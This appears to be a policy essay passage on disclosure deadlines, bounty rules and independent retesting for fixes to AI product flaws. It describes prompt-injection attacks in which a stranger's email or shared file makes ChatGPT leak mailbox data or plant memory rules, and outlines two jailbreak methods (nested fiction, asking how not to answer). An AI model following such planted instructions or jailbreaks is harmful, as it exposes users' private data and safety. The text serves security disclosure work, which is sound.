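Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), a shorter alert for customers, calls ShadowLeak the "predecessor" and says the new attack circumvented the guardrails OpenAI had built against it. In both attacks, a stranger's email gave ChatGPT instructions, and ChatGPT leaked mailbox data by opening links to the attacker's server. Radware's example links use the same web domain in both posts, which suggests that OpenAI had not simply blocked the domain.

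*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* treats the case as typical of AI products, whose guardrails tend to block one attack technique without fixing the broader class of flaws. This slightly understates the first restriction, which stopped any attack that built a link from stolen data, whatever the payload. But ChatGPT could still open a stranger's links while it had access to private mail, and ZombieAgent relied on that. An engineer checking the restriction could reasonably have asked what an attacker might do with unaltered links. This part of ZombieAgent is a new technique, but it has the same root cause and is close enough to the original report to count as unfinished work.

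Other parts of the same report are harder to trace to ShadowLeak. ChatGPT has a memory feature that keeps information between conversations. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using memory after reading from a connected service such as Gmail in the same chat, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and then read from the service. A shared file could plant a rule in memory that made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it before answering each new message. Radware also changed a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that didn't require leaking any data. The ShadowLeak report was about a Deep Research agent reading mail, so it gave OpenAI little reason to examine the order in which ChatGPT used memory and connected services.

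A single deadline for the whole ZombieAgent report is therefore crude. Radware could have asked for a quick repair of the link bypass and allowed longer for the memory flaw. But the planted rule did the most damage when ChatGPT could also send data out, so publishing the link bypass early would have made the unrepaired memory flaw more dangerous.

### What bounty rules imply

Bounty programmes routinely decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, because the answer determines whether they pay twice. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic pays one bounty for "multiple vulnerabilities caused by one underlying issue". If two researchers report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first, provided it can fully reproduce the report.

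The company applied similar reasoning to reports about Claude Code's permission prompt. It planned to close new ones as duplicates if its broader fix would cover them, although it still welcomed them. For payment purposes, a new technique with the same root cause can therefore count as the old flaw, even before the vendor has fixed that flaw.

The rules don't cover how closing a report as a duplicate affects the disclosure clock. A vendor that does this is claiming that it already knew about the underlying flaw, so it can't consistently ask for a full new waiting period on the ground that the flaw was new. The waiting period should run from the earlier report, or from the day the vendor's own staff found the flaw.

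The researcher usually cannot see either date. Anthropic also requires written confirmation before publication, with no exception for duplicates. A researcher who reported a new permission-prompt bypass in May 2026 could have received no bounty and no publication date while waiting for a broad fix whose schedule only Anthropic knew. Rapid7 avoids part of this problem by stating that someone else's duplicate report does not affect its own timeline.

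Vendors have a good reason to group reports. If Anthropic paid separately for every wording that got past the prompt, researchers would have an incentive to submit hundreds of trivial variations, and the company would spend its time sorting them instead of working on the broader fix. With a single bounty, a researcher who finds the root cause also earns as much as one who finds twenty symptoms.

Paying once for several variants of a flaw can discourage people from checking whether a fix is complete. A researcher who finds three techniques before the fix may receive one payment for all of them, so they could earn more by reporting one and saving the others until the vendor closes the case. That depends on whether the vendor treats a bypass of its fix as a new issue, which Anthropic's rules do not specify. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) pays for flaws that result from bad patches, which gives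 researchers a reason to look for them.

### Three restart rules on the ShadowLeak dates

Radware did not publish a deadline for either report. Suppose it had given OpenAI 90 days for ShadowLeak, ending on 16 September 2025. The table shows when the details of ZombieAgent would have become public under different rules, counting from Radware's report on 26 September. For Rapid7, also suppose that CERT/CC heard about the flaw the same day.

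| Rule for variants | ZombieAgent becomes public | Compared with the fix on 16 December |
|---|---|---|
| Always restart, with a full 90 days | 25 December | 9 days after |
| Never restart, as in Project Zero's 2021 rule | 26 September | 81 days before |
| Short new clock, ZDI's 30 days | 26 October | 51 days before |
| Short new clock, Rapid7's maximum of 45 days | 10 November | 36 days before |
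| Short new clock, ZDI's 60 days | 25 November | 21 days before |

Always restarting the clock could delay publication indefinitely if each new clock applies to the whole case. Restarting looks best here because OpenAI took 81 days, but Radware found the bypass after ShadowLeak was already public, so a new clock could not delay the original publication. If Radware had found the bypass on 10 September and the new clock had covered the whole case, publication of both attacks would have moved to 9 December. Another bypass found on 1 December would have moved it to 1 March 2026.

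The risk depends on how often researchers find bypasses. If the chance of finding one before each deadline is *q*, the average number of extra waiting periods is *q*/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 15%, the average delay is at most about 16 days, which a researcher could tolerate. If *q* is 80%, the average is four extra periods, or up to 360 days. Nobody knows the value of *q* for hosted AI products, but it could well be high for prompt injection. The rule would then reward the wrong behaviour, because a vendor that made a series of narrow repairs could keep the flaw private longer than one that made no repair.

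A milder version of the rule gives the variant a new clock but keeps the original's disclosure date. This prevents indefinite delay as long as the researcher can describe the original without revealing the variant. That was possible with ShadowLeak because the original method no longer worked. It is much harder when the variant is just the original text translated into Portuguese.

If variants never get a new clock, the vendor may have no time to respond. The ShadowLeak deadline had passed ten days before Radware reported ZombieAgent, so Radware would have published the details immediately, four days before Bugcrowd reproduced the attack. OpenAI would have learned of it at the same time as everyone else. Anyone could have copied the attack, which by Radware's account worked every time and required no click from the user.

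OpenAI would probably have acted faster if the attack had been public, since the October enquiry suggests that nobody may have worked on the case for some of the 81 days. But even a few days of exposure could be serious for people whose mailboxes contain password-reset codes.

The rule works better when the researcher finds the variant early. Three days after reporting the Comet flaw to Perplexity, Brave found that the first fix was incomplete. Perplexity still had more than three weeks before publication, so it did not need a new clock. Radware similarly added stronger versions of both attacks within days of reporting the originals.

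A short new clock avoids both extremes, but every version in the table would have led to ZombieAgent's publication before OpenAI fixed it. ZDI would probably have chosen 60 days if it rated the flaw critical or high, because the first restriction gave some protection and there was no sign of imminent exploitation. OpenAI would then have missed the deadline by three weeks. Vendors may work faster when they know a deadline is coming, and Gorenc says cutting ZDI's standard period from 180 to 120 days helped reduce the time vendors took to fix flaws. But his evidence comes from ordinary software, and a vendor can meet a short deadline with another narrow filter.

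A short clock of 30 days still seems the best default for reworded payloads, new payloads for the same technique, and new techniques that the vendor could reasonably have found from the first report. That is demanding, but it gives the vendor time to reproduce the attack and block it. An attack that causes the same harm by a very different route should get the ordinary waiting period. If the researcher held back a reworded version for the retest, that version should still get the short clock, because the vendor had no chance to test its fix against it.

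Repeated short clocks can also add up to a long delay, so there should be a limit. After a second bypass of the same fix, for example, the researcher could publish a general account on the existing deadline and withhold only the working payload. The difference between a short clock and a full one is also shrinking. Project Zero's ordinary waiting period will fall to 30 days in 2028, matching ZDI's fastest tier for bad patches.

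Customers can be told that a fix has failed before any of these deadlines expires. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced the vendor, product and deadline for each report within about a week of making it, without technical details. Willis concedes that this may bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws only they can repair, a group that includes every hosted AI company. A researcher who finds a variant could likewise announce that the earlier fix is incomplete and say when details will follow. If Radware had done this on 26 September, a week after publishing the original attack in full, it would have told attackers that the ShadowLeak fix could be bypassed. It would also have given companies a reason to disconnect ChatGPT from their mail during the 81 days that OpenAI took to fix the variant.

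## Who decides when the vendor and the researcher disagree?

A short disclosure deadline for a failed fix applies only if someone accepts that the fix failed. In practice the vendor usually decides, because it keeps the record of the report and can mark it resolved. The researcher can't change that record but can publish a retest that contradicts it, as Brave did with Comet. Customers then have no good way to tell which claim is right.

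Sometimes the vendor gives no decision for the researcher to dispute. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only response was an automated reply.

### Retests on bounty platforms

HackerOne hosts Anthropic's bounty programme. Under HackerOne's *Retesting* rules, a vendor that has deployed a fix can invite the researcher to repeat the attack. The researcher then states whether they can still reproduce the flaw and adds a short summary with evidence.

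The vendor then approves or rejects this result. If it approves a finding that the flaw is fixed, the report closes. If it approves a finding that the attack still works, the report stays open for another fix. If it rejects either finding, it has to explain why in writing, and the report stays open. A vendor therefore can't use the retest itself to close a report over the researcher's objection. But the vendor decides whether to hold a retest, and the procedure doesn't provide for anyone else to review a rejected finding.

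Researchers who retest a fix earn a fee whether or not the attack still works, provided the vendor approves their finding. HackerOne sets a minimum of $50 and normally suggests $50 to $500. The lower fees pay for little more than a quick check. Ruling out a 1% success rate would take 300 attempts, or 15 hours at three minutes each, so the researcher would earn about $3 an hour at the minimum fee and $33 at the top of the suggested range.

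HackerOne asks researchers whether they can reproduce the report, which points them to the original payload. Bugcrowd's *Submission Retesting* describes a broader check, in which researchers repeat the original steps and can earn more if they bypass the patch. The broader check suits AI products better because a reworded attack often still works after a patch.

The result of a retest can also affect publication. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, either side can request public disclosure once the report has closed, although individual programmes may add conditions. A researcher who truthfully reports that the attack still works keeps the report open, and so must wait longer to request disclosure.

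### What mediators can do

A researcher who disagrees with a vendor's decision can ask HackerOne to mediate. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* limits this to decisions that conflict with broad industry standards or with a commitment on the vendor's programme page. The researcher also needs a positive "signal", a score based on their past reports. HackerOne first emails the vendor, asking it to try to settle the matter within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the evidence and decides how far to escalate the case.

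HackerOne's examples of disputes for mediation concern severity, payment, duplicates, scope and slow replies. None is about a fix that doesn't work, but HackerOne asks for full evidence when a researcher reports a bypass, so its mediators would presumably consider a dispute about one. They won't take a case if the report closed more than three months ago. If an old flaw returned in a later model, the researcher would probably have to file a new report.

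HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, written for vendors, describes the mediators as former security analysts who can recommend that a vendor reconsider and can bring in HackerOne's triage staff to change a report. HackerOne doesn't promise that anyone will rerun the attack. It can pay a researcher from its Make It Right Fund if it believes a vendor mishandled a report, but the payment doesn't change the product.

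Other platforms go further in some respects. Immunefi's *Mediation* provides for a technical assessment by a platform staff member when the dispute is technical, which is closer to what is needed to settle a disagreement about a fix. Intigriti will rule for one side, but it leaves severity to the company. If both sides have valid arguments, it sends the researcher a €75 merchandise voucher.

HackerOne once told TechTarget that it had ruled for researchers in 74% of valid mediation requests. HackerOne decides which requests are valid, and the outcomes it described were about policy commitments, severity and payment, so the figure is a poor guide to how researchers would fare in a dispute over a fix.

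### CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks

CERT/CC doesn't depend on bounty customers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that under its model no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) is an example of how it handles flaws in several AI products at once.

In the first jailbreak, called Inception, the user asks the assistant to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second one inside it where the assistant has no safeguards. In the second, the user asks how the assistant should *not* answer a question, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden requests. CERT/CC lists eight services affected by the first jailbreak and seven by the second, and nearly the same wording worked on all of them.

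Under "Solution", CERT/CC writes that various vendors "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". This is the closest it comes to saying that anyone fixed anything. It doesn't name the vendors, describe the changes or mention a retest. It also gives the purpose of the changes but not their result, and refers to one jailbreak when there were two.

The individual vendor entries don't support it either. CERT/CC lists seven companies, six of them with the status "Unknown" and no statement. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is among the affected services. DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak is "Not Affected", yet CERT/CC also lists DeepSeek as affected by it. In its statement, DeepSeek didn't deny that the attack worked, but called it a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability and promised to keep improving its protections.

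Some vendors may have told CERT/CC more than it published, but a customer reading the note can't tell whether either attack still works on any of these services.

CERT/CC notified all seven companies, five of them on 6 March 2025, and made the problem public on 25 April, which would be hard for a researcher working alone. It can therefore end a stalemate over publication, but in this case it did not settle whether the problem was fixed.

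### What newer proposals say about confirming a fix

The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would take in reports, grade them, and coordinate fixes and disclosure, but their proposal does not include checking that fixes work. The clearing house would also publish how long each company took to fix jailbreaks in each model, so it would need a date for every fix. If it accepted the vendor's date, a narrow filter deployed on the first day would look better than a thorough repair a month later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent expert to hear appeals, but those appeals would be about how the vendor had graded a jailbreak.

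The standing procedure that CNAS recommends, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency, comes closer. Officials who had reproduced an attack "and its variants" could repeat their attempts after the vendor's change. CNAS proposes making the attempts only before the change, to establish how dangerous the jailbreak is and how strongly the government should respond. The two agencies would also authorise public disclosure, so a researcher might have to wait for the government's permission instead of the vendor's.

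In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source tool that turns one report into a standard file and sends it to several developers and coordinators. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name. A FLARE-AI report can include all of this, along with steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and a session identifier that lets the vendor find the original exchange in its logs. If a vendor replied that it couldn't reproduce the attack, the vendor and the researcher could at least check whether they had tested the same thing.

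FLARE-AI can also record that a flaw is "remediated", but Longpre and colleagues don't specify a test for that status. The tool can send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff will review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

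The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute had earlier published principles for programmes that collect jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three. A programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what success looks like. The developer should deal with known weaknesses before launch. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs. This would help with a retest, but the two agencies left open how developers should mitigate reported weaknesses, so they set no standard for judging whether a mitigation was enough.

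### Why a severity scale doesn't settle it

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners in Project Glasswing. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- Breadth: how many targets and types of attack it works for
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
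- Discoverability: how easily attackers can obtain the technique

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Graders can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if no near-term mitigation exists, for example because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. However, Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as fixing a jailbreak.

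A grade can also fall without any fix. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

But publishing a technique can raise the grade, because its discoverability score is zero while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and rises to the maximum once it is public. If a researcher published because the vendor's fix had failed, the vendor could cite the higher grade as evidence that publication had made matters worse.

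A shared scale could still have helped with Fable 5, where the company and the government disagreed mainly about severity. CNAS proposes four axes of its own, including "depth", which distinguishes jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that keep working through long tasks. This distinction is useful for planning a retest, because a safeguard that holds for one question may fail later in a conversation.

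### Could a test dataset close a report?

At the DEF CON 32 contest, which paid for reports backed by test cases, the vendor's side judged the reports. The panel's members came from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, and the UL Research Institutes, its partner in the model's safety programme, although Longpre and colleagues describe the panel as independent. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases. According to *To Err is AI*, 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

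The panel wanted evidence of a systematic flaw and most often rejected reports that only demonstrated a known weakness. It introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. After one day, it stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks because it received so many. The contest software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not leave out failed attempts.

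A dataset could also be used to decide whether to close a report, if the two sides agreed on the passing result when the researcher first reported the flaw. For example, the report on the email assistant might come with 40 emails containing hidden instructions, with 20 going to the vendor and 20 held by a third party. After the vendor announces a fix, the third party tests each of its emails ten times in the live product, and the report closes if the assistant never leaks a code.

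If all 200 attempts fail, the rule of three puts the success rate for emails of this kind below 1.5%. But ten attempts with the same email aren't fully independent, so with the correction used earlier and an *r* of 0.2, the 200 attempts count as about 71, and the limit rises to roughly 4%. The vendor and the researcher would have to decide beforehand whether that is low enough to count as fixed.

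Participants in the contest had no tool for labelling answers as safe or unsafe, and the automatic scoring confused them more than it helped. For a jailbreak, the vendor and the researcher would therefore need to agree beforehand on who judges whether the answers are safe.

The test must also cover the whole product. The organisers had set OLMo's safety filter, WildGuard, to prompt OLMo again with an instruction to refuse when it detected a harmful request, rather than insert a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier than expected. Running the dataset on the model alone would have missed the problem.

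Sometimes the test itself is at fault. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* identifies gaps in areas such as malicious code in HarmBench, one of the test collections behind OLMo's documentation. If a report shows that a test omits a whole category of attack, passing it proves little until someone adds the missing cases.

A vendor can also make the test irrelevant by changing what it promises. When one participant showed OLMo giving legal advice, some of it invented, the panel changed the documentation to rule out that use. This resolved the report, although the model could still give the same advice.

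### Objections to an outside judge

A vendor might tailor its fix to the test by training a classifier on the cases it has seen. The withheld emails guard against this for only one round, because the third party has to run them on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can log them. Each later round needs new cases, which researchers could supply if they were paid for workarounds, as they are on Bugcrowd.

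Expert judgement also takes a lot of effort. *To Err is AI* compares judging each report to a small peer review, and the panel coped with 200 only by doing quick checks first. It sometimes needed specialists, such as people who knew the legal system. Cattell and colleagues proposed a panel for contested reports and expected it to have little work because reporters and vendors would settle the vast majority of cases directly, as they do with ordinary software. That may be optimistic for AI products, where it is harder for the two sides to establish whether a fix works. But a panel that heard only disputed fixes would still see far fewer cases than one that judged every report.

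Secrecy is a more serious problem. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports. A body that retests fixes can't do the same, because it has to keep the attacks. It could limit the danger by accepting only disputed cases and deleting the attacks once each case closes. Vendors' secrets are less at risk, since a retest needs only ordinary access to the product and the date of the change.

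Vendors may also resist because they fear liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a company's records of its models' risks could help people suing it prove negligence. An independent finding that a fix had failed would be such a record. But a finding that the fix worked would help the vendor, and would be more convincing than the vendor's own statement.

Whoever judges these disputes also has to be paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to fund the clearing house's bounties, and vendors already pay for retests on HackerOne. But a judge who relies on vendors for income has a reason not to upset them. Public money would avoid that, but the government was itself a party in the Fable 5 case. One way to reduce the conflict is to charge every participating vendor a fixed fee in advance and have the judge publish each result with the number of attempts.

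The vendor and the researcher don't need a new institution to agree on a test for when the flaw counts as fixed. The best time to agree is when the vendor accepts the report, before either side knows how the fix will perform.
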